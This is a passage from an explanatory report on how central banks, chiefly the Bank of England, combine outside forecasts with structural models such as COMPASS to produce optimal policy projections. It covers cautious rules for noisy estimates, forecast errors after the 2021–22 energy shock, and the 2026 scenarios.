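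If the bank needs only a good baseline, the objection has limited force, because the staff can impose the average on a structural model and use that model to explain it. Giacomini suggests that part of the explanation may need only a Phillips curve or an account of what is happening in one sector, not a DSGE model. An explanation can also be coherent and still be wrong.

The objection is more serious when the committee has to choose a policy. The 2026 paper by Adrian and colleagues proposes keeping the scenarios separate and giving each a weight. Committee members can then see whether they disagree about the shocks, about how the economy works or about which outcomes matter most. But the best policy is generally not the weighted average of the best policies for each scenario, because policy, expectations and outcomes affect one another. Brignone and colleagues add that the bank may need to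 act in advance against some risks but can wait to see whether others materialise.

Weights that suit a forecast can give the wrong estimate of a rate change's effect. Suppose a bank gives equal weight to a DSGE model, in which a rate rise lowers inflation by 0.4 percentage points, and an autoregression that contains no interest rate. If the staff run both models with the higher rate, the average inflation forecast falls by only 0.2 points. Equal weights may be right for the forecast, but the estimate of policy's effect should come from the DSGE model alone. The staff should therefore use the average as the baseline and subtract the full 0.4 points from it to account for the rate rise.

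## Policy analysis built on a forecast from another source

A central bank can take its forecast from one source and its estimates of what interest rates do from another, and combine them to predict what would happen under a different policy. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, proved that this works in a wide class of linear models, including the Smets–Wouters model and many others like it. The calculation is:

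*outcome under another policy = baseline forecast + effects of the policy shocks that would bring that policy about*

In the same year, Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters published a related result that can be used to test whether a bank could improve on a planned decision. Staff do not have to know which shocks lie behind the forecast, which can come from a survey, an average of statistical models or a committee's judgement.

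### The best rate change for a given forecast

Suppose a forecast covers two periods and assumes the interest rate follows its planned path. It shows inflation above target in both periods and output falling below its sustainable level in the second. A policy model supplies the effects of setting the rate 1 point above the plan.

| | Inflation gap, period 1 | Inflation gap, period 2 | Output gap, period 1 | Output gap, period 2 |
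|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline forecast | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Effect of a 1-point rise | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Outcome after a 1-point rise | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Outcome after a 0.21-point rise | 0.96 | 0.41 | −0.11 | −0.61 |

The committee gives all four gaps equal weight and wants to minimise the sum of their squares, which economists call the loss. The loss is 1.5 in the baseline, and a 1-point rise would increase it to 1.9 because output would fall so far. The best change is:

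*best change = −(sum of each effect × its baseline gap) ÷ (sum of squared effects)*

This gives (0.2 + 0.2 + 0 − 0.25) ÷ (0.04 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.15 ÷ 0.70, or a rise of 0.21 points. The loss falls only to 1.47, because higher rates cannot lower inflation much without reducing output that is already weak.

Suppose another forecaster expects an output gap of 0 in period 2. The effects of policy are the same, but the best rise is 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or 0.57 points. The forecast alone has changed the advice, although it contains no information about the effects of interest rates. If the estimated effects of policy were all half as large, the best rise for the original forecast would double to 0.43 points.

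### From one decision to a new rule

In the models that McKay and Wolf consider, households and firms respond to the interest rates they expect, whatever the reason for those rates. They behave the same way whether the central bank adopts a new policy rule or keeps the old one and announces departures that lead to the same path. Staff can therefore estimate the effects of past departures and combine them to reproduce the path that a new rule would imply. In these models, this method avoids the Lucas critique even though a new rule changes the whole path of rates that people expect.

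For example, suppose that after a price shock the inflation gap will be 2 in period 1 and 1 in period 2, and the bank's usual policy would set the rate gap at the same values. The bank is considering a rule that sets the rate gap at twice the inflation gap. Staff have estimates for two kinds of policy shock. A surprise 1-point rise in the rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points in the same period. A 1-point rise in period 2 that the bank announces in period 1 lowers inflation by 0.5 points in both periods, because firms look ahead when they set prices.

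If *a* is the size of the surprise in period 1 and *b* is the size of the announced rise, the new rule requires:

*2 + a = 2 × (2 − 0.5a − 0.5b)*

*1 + b = 2 × (1 − 0.5b)*

The solution is *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.5.

| | Rate gap, period 1 | Rate gap, period 2 | Inflation gap, period 1 | Inflation gap, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual policy | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| New rule, which people know from period 1 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 1.375 | 0.75 |
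| New rule, which the bank imposes by surprise in each period | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The bottom row uses Christopher Sims and Tao Zha's 1995 method, which needs only one kind of policy shock. People in period 1 do not expect the rise in period 2, so inflation is higher than it would be if they understood the rule, even though the interest rate is also higher. McKay and Wolf avoid this error by choosing all the shocks at the start, so that the rule holds in people's expectations as well as in the outcomes.

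### Conditions for adding effects to a forecast

The result requires the equations for households and firms to be linear, so that each percentage point on the interest rate always has the same effect. McKay and Wolf therefore recommend the method for comparing ways of stabilising the economy, such as different Taylor rules, but not for changes in the inflation target. The method still works with a lower limit on the interest rate, because the limit restricts the bank's choices without changing how households and firms behave. However, linear equations cannot describe a sudden loss of public faith in the inflation target.

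Policy must also affect people only through the interest rates they expect. This condition fails if the bank knows something about the economy that the public does not. People may then take a rate rise as a sign that the bank expects inflation, and the strength of that inference depends on the rule they think the bank follows. The effects of past rate rises would be a poor guide to the effects of a rule that led people to interpret the same rise differently.

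Finally, staff need estimates for enough different policy shocks. To reproduce any path of interest rates over 20 quarters, they would need 20 shocks that each move the path in a different way. Researchers have only a few, so McKay and Wolf choose the combination of available shocks that comes closest to satisfying the new rule. They used two well-known series of US policy shocks, one with brief effects on interest rates and one with more gradual effects, to predict how the economy would respond to a fall in investment under five policies. The combinations came close to matching every policy except a fixed interest rate.

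The forecast has to be good, but the forecaster does not need to identify the shocks behind it. Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, tested this by treating the Smets–Wouters model as the real economy. The model has seven kinds of shock, which nobody could identify from output, inflation and interest rates alone, but forecasts from those three variables had error variances at most about 10% larger than those of the best possible forecasts. Using these forecasts, the researchers predicted almost exactly how volatile the model economy would be under a different policy rule.

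A DSGE model with misleadingly named shocks, such as the "wage mark-up" shock, can therefore give the right answer about policy if its forecasts are good and it gets the effects of policy right. The test favours the method, however, because the researchers used the true effects of policy in their artificial economy, whereas a real central bank has to estimate them.

### Optimal policy projections

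Central banks were combining outside forecasts with policy models long before this proof. Svensson and Tetlow (2005), in *Optimal Policy Projections*, started from the Greenbook, the forecast that the Federal Reserve's staff prepared for policymakers. They found the judgement terms that made FRB/US reproduce that forecast, kept those terms fixed, and looked for the interest rate path that would minimise a stated loss. An optimal policy projection consists of that path and the resulting outcomes.

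Svensson and Tetlow applied the method to a Greenbook forecast from February 1997, at the start of a boom, and to another from its peak. They report that the projections performed much better than simulations with a Taylor rule. Some of this advantage arises because they chose the path to minimise the loss in FRB/US and then measured the loss in the same model. If FRB/US was wrong about the effects of interest rates, the simple rule might have done better in practice.

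Hebden and Winkler (2021), in *Impulse-Based Computation of Policy Counterfactuals*, showed that staff can compute counterfactuals using only forecasts of the variables in the loss function or policy rule and the responses of those variables to announced changes in interest rates, without running the full model each time. Even for a model with hundreds of equations, these inputs fit in a few tables, so staff can easily repeat the exercise with responses from another model.

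Hebden and Winkler took their baseline forecast from the median projections that Federal Reserve policymakers made around 2015. They took the policy effects from two models that had not produced that baseline, the Smets–Wouters model and a linear version of FRB/US. The projected interest rates turned out to be close to the best path. A Taylor-type rule would have meant higher rates, lower inflation and more unemployment that year.

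Economists at the ECB published a similar toolkit in 2021, and economists at the Bundesbank published one in 2024. The policy brief *A primer on optimal policy projections* recommends the method as a flexible way to advise policymakers on different scenarios. Alati and colleagues explain that the procedures give the same results if they share the same assumptions about expectations and the same set of policy effects.

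### The Bank of England's five steps

The Bank of England's staff show the Monetary Policy Committee optimal policy projections each quarter. Alati and colleagues set out the routine:

1. Estimate the current state of the economy from past data.
2. Find the shocks that make the model reproduce the forecast.
3. Discard the monetary policy shocks, which explain why the forecast's interest rate path differs from the model's policy rule.
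4. Solve the model again with a different policy, either a simple rule or the minimisation of a loss.
5. Run the new version from the same starting point with the remaining shocks.

Discarding the policy shocks removes the old policy from the forecast, and solving the model again adds the new one. Keeping the other shocks preserves the committee's judgements about energy prices, wages and everything else in the new projection.

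The loss in each quarter is:

*loss = (inflation − 2)² + 0.25 × (output gap)² + 60 × (change in interest rate)²*

With these weights, the committee would dislike an output gap of 2% as much as inflation 1 percentage point away from target. The last term makes the path smoother. Economists disagree about how large its weight should be, so the staff compared projections with the past behaviour of Bank Rate. They found that weights between 30 and 90 gave similar turning points and chose the middle of that range. Because they used past policy to choose the weight, a resemblance between an optimal path and the Bank's past policy is not independent evidence that the policy was good.

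The Bank's staff usually assume that each committee will do what seems best at the time. They could instead assume commitment, which means that the bank can announce a plan and keep to it. A bank that promises tight policy for years can lower inflation now, because firms expect weaker demand later. But once inflation has fallen, the bank has a reason to break the promise. The staff generally avoid assuming commitment because today's committee cannot bind future members.

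In February 2023 inflation was about 10%, and the Bank forecast that it would fall quickly while output dropped below its sustainable level. Alati and colleagues compare three policies given this forecast. Under a rule that responds to current inflation, Bank Rate rose to a higher peak than financial markets expected and then fell quickly. A rule that responds to inflation five quarters ahead gave much lower rates, because inflation was forecast to have fallen by then. The optimal projection was between the two, with several more rate rises than markets expected, followed by slower cuts than under the rule based on current inflation.

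Changing the forecast can change this routine's advice, as it did in the two-period example. In August 2025 the Bank's central forecast showed inflation peaking at 4% and then returning to target. The optimal projection kept Bank Rate roughly flat for the rest of the year, then lowered it gradually. In a scenario with more persistent inflation, the cuts were slower. The rule based on inflation five quarters ahead gave a similar near-term path for Bank Rate in both cases, but it left inflation above target throughout the three-year forecast in the scenario with more persistent inflation.

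A poor forecast can make an optimal path for interest rates irrelevant. In February 2018 the Bank expected inflation to be close to 2% by early 2022, and the optimal path was close to what markets expected. By early 2022 inflation was far above target, and the interest rates in the 2018 projection no longer suited the economy. The outcomes in any such projection also depend on people expecting the whole path. If investors expect a different path, changing this month's rate alone will not produce those outcomes.

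### Why long-lasting rate changes still need a model

Economists have good evidence about the effects of interest rate rises that last a few quarters, but much less about rises that last for years or that a central bank announces years ahead. Caravello and colleagues reviewed the main series of US policy shocks and found that nearly all of them moved interest rates only briefly. Even shocks that researchers had labelled "forward guidance", meaning news about future rates, had only slightly longer-lasting effects.

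Caravello and colleagues therefore use empirical estimates where these exist and a structural model for the rest. They use the model only to extend the estimated effects of short-lived changes to longer-lasting ones. It does not have to explain past recessions or describe the central bank's usual rule.

They compared four versions of a DSGE model. In the first, a single household represents everyone. In the second, households differ in income and wealth, and some cannot borrow. The other two are behavioural variants of these, in which firms and wage-setters give less weight to events further in the future. The weight falls by 35% for each quarter of delay, so an event one year ahead gets a weight of 18% and an event four years ahead gets 0.1%.

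All four versions matched the estimated effects of short-lived rate changes about equally well. Caravello and colleagues then simulated a rate change announced four years in advance. The two standard versions gave almost the same results. Differences between households can strengthen or weaken the effects of monetary policy, but these influences largely cancelled out once both versions had to match the same evidence on short-lived changes. The behavioural versions gave different results, with inflation responding more slowly.

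Using a forecast from another source often makes little difference to the policy conclusions. One exercise estimated how much the US economy would have varied between 1960 and 2019 if the Federal Reserve had always minimised a loss with equal weights on inflation, the output gap and changes in the interest rate.

| Volatility, 1960–2019 | Output | Inflation | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 3.05 | 1.98 | 2.93 |
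| Estimated effects of short-lived changes only | 2.15 | 1.80 | 2.84 |
| With one representative household | 1.80 | 1.67 | 3.75 |
| With different households | 1.77 | 1.63 | 3.50 |
| Behavioural, one representative household | 1.58 | 1.68 | 3.69 |
| Behavioural, different households | 1.54 | 1.67 | 3.53 |

The estimates alone account for more than half of the reduction in output volatility, whichever model supplies the rest. Results were similarly consistent across models in an exercise for the Great Recession. Without a lower limit on interest rates, the best policy would have cut the federal funds rate to about −5%. The Federal Reserve could not have achieved all of these gains, because the calculation uses relationships estimated from the whole period, which nobody knew in 1960 or even in 2008.

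The choice of model mattered much more for the inflation that began in 2021. The mid-2021 forecast showed high inflation lasting a long time, so the best response depended on the effects of interest rates far in the future. In both standard versions, the Federal Reserve could have lowered inflation with little loss of output by promising tight policy in the distant future, and could even have kept near-term rates below the baseline forecast. With the behavioural frictions, that promise had little effect, so the Federal Reserve would have had to raise near-term rates somewhat above the baseline and accept lower output in return for slightly lower inflation. Estimates of the effects of short-lived rate changes could not show which version was right.

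A bank can judge a rate change for the next few quarters largely from evidence, but the effects of a plan for several years depend on how far ahead people look. For optimal policy projections, Bank of England staff use a version of COMPASS in which households and firms are partly short-sighted, which reduces the model's excessive response to announced rate changes. On Caravello and colleagues' evidence, this assumption probably matters more for the projections than the share of households in COMPASS that spend all their income.

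### How much to trust noisy estimates

The best rise of 0.21 points in the two-period example treats the estimated effects as exact. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, call this the plug-in rule and advise central banks against it. They recommend a cautious rule from the 1960s, which economists usually associate with William Brainard. For one interest rate and equal weights it is:

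*cautious change = −(sum of each effect × its gap) ÷ (sum of squared effects + sum of squared standard errors)*

If each of the four effects has a standard error of 0.2, the squared standard errors add up to 0.16. The best rise falls from 0.21 points to 0.15 ÷ 0.86, or 0.17 points, because a bigger rate change magnifies any mistake in the estimates. A 1-point change adds 0.16 to the expected loss, while a half-point change adds only 0.04.

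Errors in the forecast do not call for the same caution. They raise the expected loss by the same amount whatever the bank does, provided they do not share a cause with errors in the estimated effects.

The plug-in rule is most dangerous when the estimated effect is close to zero. Suppose inflation is 1 point above target and a 1-point rate rise would actually lower it by 0.5 points, but the estimate is only 0.1, with a standard error of 0.2. The plug-in rule gives a rise of 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10 points, which would push inflation 4 points below target. The cautious rule gives 0.1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04), or 2 points, which happens to bring inflation exactly to target. With a different estimation error, the cautious rule could miss the target, but by less than the plug-in rule could.

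A bank that worried only about the worst case would go further and ignore the estimates. With several targets, changing interest rates might improve one only by making another worse, and acting on noisy estimates would then do harm on average. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that keeping to the existing plan gives the best guarantee against this harm, but they consider that approach too extreme. For a single policy instrument, they calculate that the cautious rule's expected loss is at most about 10% higher than the loss from keeping to the plan. When the estimates are precise, the cautious rule's loss can be far lower.

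They also applied both rules to 90 Federal Reserve forecasts from 1980 to 2022, with inflation and unemployment as the targets. The cautious change in the federal funds rate was about 71% of the plug-in change each time. In simulations based on these forecasts, each rule did better about half the time, but the plug-in rule occasionally led to very large mistakes. The average extra loss was equivalent to inflation or unemployment staying 0.47 percentage points away from target for five years.

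Kitagawa and Martinalli reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They compared the plug-in rule with a Bayesian rule, which means choosing the path with the lowest expected loss given the remaining uncertainty about policy's effects. In simulations, the Bayesian rule had a lower expected loss for at least 95% of the effects they considered plausible. For the United States in 2006–07, the path chosen under the Bayesian rule was tightening followed by some easing, whether the central bank surprised people or announced its plan. This was not true of the plug-in rule. The simulations assume that the researchers have described the uncertainty correctly, so they may overstate the benefit in practice.

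The cautious rule makes smaller changes to the baseline path of interest rates, but it does not necessarily keep rates steady. If the forecast assumes the path that markets expect, the rule moves the bank closer to that path, even if the path includes several large rises. A committee that thinks the baseline path is wrong should therefore not treat staying close to it as the safe choice.

A bank can also have good reason to forecast with a VAR but estimate the effects of its policy with local projections, even when both use the same data. A VAR with few lags tends to give precise but somewhat biased estimates. A local projection, which estimates the effect at each horizon with a separate regression, has less bias but more noise. Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer local projections for a bank that wants protection against bad outcomes, because the cautious rule already allows for noise but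 cannot correct a bias that nobody has measured. In forecasting, accepting some bias to reduce noise is often worthwhile, as the record of Bayesian VARs shows.

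## How the Bank of England organises its models and forecasts

The Bank of England combines statistical and structural models in a single forecast. Statistical models supply the first few quarters, the structural model COMPASS supplies most of the rest, and staff and policymakers adjust the result. The staff also use a version of COMPASS to estimate the effects of different interest rates.

### From the 1999 model to COMPASS

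The Bank has built its forecasts around three models since 1999. The first was semi-structural, and its successor, BEQM, relied more on theory. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) dates BEQM's use from 2003, although other accounts give 2004. In his 2003 review, Adrian Pagan thought that the Bank could make its theory clearer without worsening the fit, but Hendry and Muellbauer's comparison suggests that BEQM did fit less well.

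COMPASS replaced BEQM in November 2011, with a suite of more than 40 supporting models. Some of these cover things that COMPASS leaves out, and others produce alternative forecasts to check against its own.

The rival forecasts could have had more influence. Pesaran and Smith report that the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office found the Bank had not integrated them into the forecast process. Committee members could see when a statistical model's results differed from the forecast, but no procedure required them to change the forecast or explain the difference.

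### How staff figures become the committee's forecast

Work on each quarterly forecast begins in earnest about six weeks before a policy meeting, as Bernanke (2024) explains in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*. The staff write a first draft, revise it with members of the Monetary Policy Committee, and submit the final version for the committee's approval. The Bank of England lists the main sources of the figures:

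| Part of the forecast | Main source |
|---|---|
| Inflation, first three quarters | Regressions on the detailed components of the consumer price index |
| GDP and the labour market, first two quarters | Regressions that combine surveys with official data |
| The rest of the three-year forecast | COMPASS |
| Unemployment and other variables missing from COMPASS | Simple accounting and statistical equations attached to it |
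| Effects of interest rates and credit on each sector | A separate semi-structural model |
| Wage growth | Several models that link pay to its main causes |
| Future interest rates and wholesale energy prices | Financial markets |
| Taxes and public spending | Announced government policy |

COMPASS takes the figures for the first few quarters as given, so statistical models determine where the medium-term forecast starts. At longer horizons, statistical models such as the Bank's eight-variable VAR are still mainly used as cross-checks.

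The assumptions can conflict. Suppose investors expect the government to announce higher spending, and therefore expect the Bank to raise interest rates. The forecast will include the higher interest rates but not the spending that explains them, so its figure for GDP growth will be too low.

The forecast used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement". Under a newer arrangement, the staff propose a central projection for inflation, GDP growth, unemployment and the output gap, and a majority of the committee has to agree that it is a reasonable baseline. The staff then produce broadly consistent figures for other variables, such as wages. Committee members can accept the baseline as a starting point without thinking it the most likely outcome. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a committee member, welcomes the staff's larger role but says that a clean separation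 between their responsibility and the committee's is still some way off.

### Wrong assumptions and wrong modelling

The Bank's February 2022 forecast, made shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, underestimated inflation in early 2023 by 4.7 percentage points. The error could have come from the Bank's models, its assumptions about energy prices, or both. To separate the two, staff can put the actual energy prices into a model and see how much of the error disappears.

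The Bank's forecast of August 2021 turned out even worse. It showed inflation peaking at 4.0% at the end of 2021, but in the last quarter of 2022 inflation was 10.8%, which was 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. The Bank's staff had based their assumption about gas prices on futures markets, and by the third quarter of 2022 gas cost more than four times as much as they had assumed. When they reran the forecast in COMPASS with the actual energy prices, about half of the error disappeared.

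| Source of the error in late 2022 | Approximate contribution, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Energy prices were higher than assumed | 4 |
| Other world export prices were higher than forecast | Almost 1 |
| Those export prices affected British prices more than usual | 2 |
| Everything else, on balance | Just over 1 |

The first row is a wrong assumption, the second is an error in the staff's own forecast for the world economy, and the third is a modelling error, since the models understated how quickly and fully British firms would pass on import costs. The last row is what remains after subtracting the others, which the staff estimated by different methods. It also includes an error in the opposite direction that is not shown separately. In August 2021 markets expected Bank Rate to rise by 0.45 percentage points, but it eventually rose by 5.15 points, and the part of that rise that had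 taken effect by late 2022 kept inflation from going even higher.

The rerun used the version of COMPASS with the energy sector that staff added after the shock, so it benefits from hindsight. It estimates how much energy prices contributed to inflation, but it does not prove that the models of 2021 would have produced the same estimate. Taylor argues that, with the right figures for energy and other global factors, the Bank would have predicted much of the effect on inflation in 2022–24. His argument is a reasonable defence of the forecasts for the peak, but a weaker defence of those for the period that followed.

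After the peak, inflation fell more slowly than the Bank expected. Forecasts made from August 2021 onwards underestimated inflation two years ahead by nearly 2 percentage points on average, and wage growth by nearly 3. Wrong assumptions explain little of these errors. Energy prices fell faster than the forecasts of late 2021 and most of 2022 had assumed, which should have made inflation lower than forecast.

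The Bank of England attributes much of the error to second-round effects, which occur when higher prices lead workers to seek higher pay and firms raise prices again to cover the cost. A model developed by Bernanke and the economist Olivier Blanchard, applied to British data, suggests that these effects added almost 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. The committee had used its judgement to raise its forecasts to allow for them, which reduced the errors on average, but not by enough. The staff also think that wage and price setting may have changed permanently, which would be a location shift, but they have too few forecasts to tell, with only five errors at the three-year horizon.

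The errors also led the staff to change their policy model. GDP seemed to respond sooner to the rate rises than they had assumed, though by less at its peak, so they made the response faster in the version of COMPASS they use for optimal policy projections. A weaker effect is harder to reconcile with tests by Bank researchers on forecasts from 2011 to 2024, which suggest that the Bank underestimated both how strongly and how quickly interest rates reduce inflation. These tests relate only two variables at a time, so a third, such as energy prices, could distort the results. Forecast errors can show that a policy model is wrong, but they are weak evidence of what effect interest rates should have in it.

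### The forecasts against simple benchmarks

The root mean squared error (RMSE) of the Bank's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25. The staff tested whether other methods would have done better by comparing the Bank's forecasts with those from statistical models, COMPASS without judgement and outside forecasters. In the table, a figure above 1 means the alternative had a larger RMSE than the Bank's forecast.

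| RMSE relative to the Bank's, 2015–25 | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inflation** | | | | |
| Autoregression | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bayesian VAR | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| COMPASS without judgement | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of outside forecasters | not available | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **GDP growth** | | | | |
| Autoregression | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
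| Bayesian VAR | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| COMPASS without judgement | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Wage growth** | | | | |
| COMPASS without judgement | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| **Unemployment rate** | | | | |
| Autoregression | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The Bank of England concludes that none of the alternatives would have done better overall. Coroneo separately evaluated the Bank's inflation forecasts and also found them accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors.

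The Bank's clearest advantage is in the current quarter, where its staff use monthly figures, surveys and their knowledge of events. During the pandemic, for instance, they knew about lockdowns that no model could have foreseen. Two years ahead, an autoregression, which uses only past inflation, did as well as the Bank's whole system. Interest rates have much of their effect at that horizon, so the committee gets little extra accuracy where it most needs a forecast. The system may still be worth having because an autoregression cannot explain a forecast or show how a rate change would alter it.

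COMPASS without judgement was slightly more accurate than the published forecasts for inflation two and three years ahead. This doesn't show that the committee's judgement made the forecasts less accurate, because the staff tested the 2025 version of the model, which included improvements they had made after the energy shock. At horizons of one year or more, COMPASS and the Bayesian VAR also started from the staff's short-term forecasts, so their results were not fully independent of the Bank's. For wage growth one year ahead, COMPASS was much less accurate than the Bank's forecasts.

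The Bank's unemployment forecasts are its weakest. They were too high on average over 2015–25, a fault that an evaluation had already found in 2015. This is partly because the government kept extending the pandemic furlough scheme, while each forecast assumed that it would end on the announced date. The Bank also made large errors at other times, so the scheme cannot be the whole explanation.

### Bernanke's findings

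Bernanke reviewed the Bank's forecasts in 2023–24, conducting about 60 interviews and spending three weeks at the Bank before the November 2023 decision. He found that forecast accuracy had worsened about as much as at six other central banks, and thought that unusually large errors were probably inevitable. He most strongly criticised the tools the staff used.

Some of the software was out of date, and COMPASS had "significant shortcomings". The staff were so busy producing each forecast that they had too little time to test and re-estimate the models. Over the years they had added makeshift repairs that made the system unwieldy, so it was hard to run alternative scenarios or use past errors to improve the models. The statistical models may have continued to play a minor role partly because staff who were struggling to run the main model had little time to work out why another model gave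 different results.

Bernanke also criticised starting each forecast from the last one and making small changes. Combined with judgements that "paper over problems with the models", this could make the Bank slower to notice that the economy had changed. He recommended that staff regularly report large forecast errors that wrong assumptions do not explain, and examine any variable whose forecast consistently depends more on judgement than on the models.

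Bernanke recommended replacing COMPASS or at least overhauling it thoroughly. He wanted the new system to include detailed models of finance, housing and energy, several ways for interest rates to affect the economy, and wages that both respond to prices and affect them. He also said it should not assume that people's long-term inflation expectations always stay near the target. Much of this resembles Hendry and Muellbauer's earlier criticism of the Bank's models, particularly on credit, housing and expectations.

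These additions might improve policy analysis more than forecasting, since Pesaran and Smith's small equation that includes foreign inflation could already match or beat the Bank's forecasts up to a year ahead. A detailed housing sector could still be worth building, because the committee needs to know how mortgage rates affect spending. But the Bank should not expect the extra detail to make its inflation forecasts more accurate, and it may need to keep using small models alongside the new system.

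Bernanke wanted scenarios to supplement the central forecast. They could compare different interest rate paths, show the effects of particular risks, or test what would happen if one of the committee's assumptions about the economy were wrong. He also advised the committee to give less prominence to the forecast based on the market path for interest rates, because that path might not match the committee's own view.

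### The trouble with market interest rates

Taylor thinks the weaknesses of the old system came less from its technical design than from how the Bank used it, particularly its reliance on the market path. If inflation on that path ended below 2%, investors would conclude that the Bank planned to set lower rates than they expected. The committee therefore sometimes made large judgements about inflation to send the right signal about policy.

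Market rates also include a risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for bearing uncertainty, so they can be higher than the Bank Rate that investors expect. Suppose the expected Bank Rate would put inflation on its 2% target in the invented economy, where each extra point on the interest rate lowers next year's inflation by 0.5 points. If a risk premium adds 0.5 points to market rates and restrains spending as much as a higher Bank Rate would, the inflation forecast falls to 1.75%. A committee that publishes 2% anyway is implicitly assuming a positive shock of 0.25 points, and inflation will be below the forecast if that shock never comes.

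Taylor found this pattern when staff used COMPASS to explain the forecasts published since 2024. Market rates lowered inflation in the later part of each forecast, and staff had to add positive demand shocks to the model to bring it back to about 2%. These shocks did not occur, and the Bank repeatedly had to revise its forecasts from February 2025 to February 2026 towards lower inflation and more spare capacity. Taylor concludes that a central bank should not have to predict shocks to make its forecast consistent.

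The shocks that staff infer depend on the neutral rate assumed in COMPASS, which is the level of Bank Rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. This is now set at 3%. If the true neutral rate were higher, the market path would restrain the economy less, and the forecasts would need smaller shocks. The direction of the forecast errors supports Taylor's explanation, but one year of errors is weak evidence about the neutral rate.

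Taylor would prefer an interest rate path from the Bank's own models, like the one Sweden's central bank publishes. The Bank has so far kept the market path but become more explicit about its limits. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026 Press Conference* (2026) attributes the upward slope in expected market rates to risk premia. In the accompanying report, the Bank warned readers to treat its illustrative policy paths as different overall levels of restraint, not as alternative paths for Bank Rate. A higher market rate affects households and firms whatever caused it, so the Bank may need to set a lower Bank Rate to achieve the same restraint.

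### What has changed since the review

Since February 2025, the Bank has used the version of COMPASS with better modelling of energy. It has also started a series of Macro Technical Papers to document its models and methods. One was published with the January 2026 *Forecast Evaluation Report* and describes the tools behind it. The Bank also published the code and data, so outside economists can check the results or test their own models against the same forecasts.

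According to Taylor, the staff are now rebuilding the models from first principles instead of making small changes to old assumptions. The work was still going on in June 2026. Taylor called for a new version of COMPASS with a better account of the labour market, and for a new semi-structural model. The Bank gave up that type of model as its main forecasting tool more than 20 years earlier, but the new one would be one of several models.

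The Bank was already using scenarios in August 2022, when its central forecast assumed that energy prices would stay high and a scenario assumed they would fall in line with futures prices. It switched its central forecast to futures prices that November, partly because the government had used them as the basis for its cap on household energy bills. The Bank published scenarios about persistent inflation in May and November 2025, and began to use scenarios more systematically. In February 2026 it published updated versions of the November scenarios beside a central projection that assumed neither stubborn inflation nor weak demand would occur to a meaningful degree.

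### Three scenarios and no baseline

The conflict in the Middle East made that projection out of date within weeks, and in April 2026 the Bank of England replaced it with Scenarios A, B and C. It had last gone without a central projection in May 2020, at the start of the pandemic, when it published a single illustrative scenario. All three April scenarios assumed the same market path for Bank Rate, which peaked at 4.2% in 2027.

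| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak oil price, dollars a barrel | 108 | 108 | 130 |
| Energy prices after the peak | Fall in line with futures markets | Fall more slowly | Stay high for a long time |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong |
| Inflation in the second quarter of 2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation in the second quarter of 2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

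The staff used several models to build the scenarios. They estimated the second-round effects in Scenario B with the Bernanke–Blanchard model. For Scenario C, they also changed COMPASS itself so that households' and firms' recent experience of high inflation had more influence on later inflation. Changing the model, rather than adding a shock to it, allows the committee to ask how policy should respond if the economy works differently, which was one of the uses Bernanke proposed for scenarios.

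Scenario A also assumed that households would cut their spending more than usual, so the 0.3 percentage point gap between A and B in 2027 combines the effects of energy prices, household spending and wage setting. Taylor later separated the main influences by pairing each of the three energy paths with each of three strengths of second-round effects.

Across the nine combinations, energy prices account for most of the differences in inflation during the first year. The strength of the second-round effects matters much more in the second and third years. A committee that waits for clear evidence of these effects may therefore not get it for a year, and any rate change it then makes will take more time to work. The results support Taylor's wider argument that scenarios need a baseline, because readers need a common starting point to see what each assumption contributes.

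Taylor also published the forecast that the usual method would have given in April. It combined energy prices from futures markets with the committee's normal assumptions about second-round effects. The result lay between Scenarios A and B. So the Bank could have produced a baseline. By leaving it out, the committee avoided suggesting more confidence than it had, but gave the public less help in judging which outcome was most likely.

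### The baseline returns

In July 2026 the Bank again published a central projection, alongside a milder scenario and an adverse one. Danske Bank's *Bank of England Review* (2026) notes that the projection put inflation at 2.6% one year ahead, lower than in any of the three April scenarios. Oil prices had fallen since April, and inflation in June was 0.4 percentage points lower than the staff had expected. The committee still judged that inflation was more likely to be above the projection than below it.

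Energy prices then rose again, and the Bank raised its forecast for peak inflation to 4.9 per cent in November, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Bank pushes up inflation peak to 4.9 per cent*.

| Forecast published in 2026 | Inflation around the middle of 2027 |
|---|---|
| February, central projection | About 2% |
| April, Scenarios A, B and C | 2.9%, 3.2% and 5.6% |
| July, central projection | 2.6% |
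| November, central projection | 4.9% |

The central projection changed so much mainly because it follows the energy prices implied by futures markets, so a better model of the British economy would not have prevented this. The scenarios were more useful as a warning, since Scenario C was closer to the November forecast than either A or B. But Scenario C assumed strong second-round effects, and in November the Bank of England still saw only limited evidence of higher energy prices spreading to wages and other prices. The committee raised Bank Rate that month partly because activity had been stronger than expected since July, which made such effects more likely.

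## How the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and others combine models and judgement

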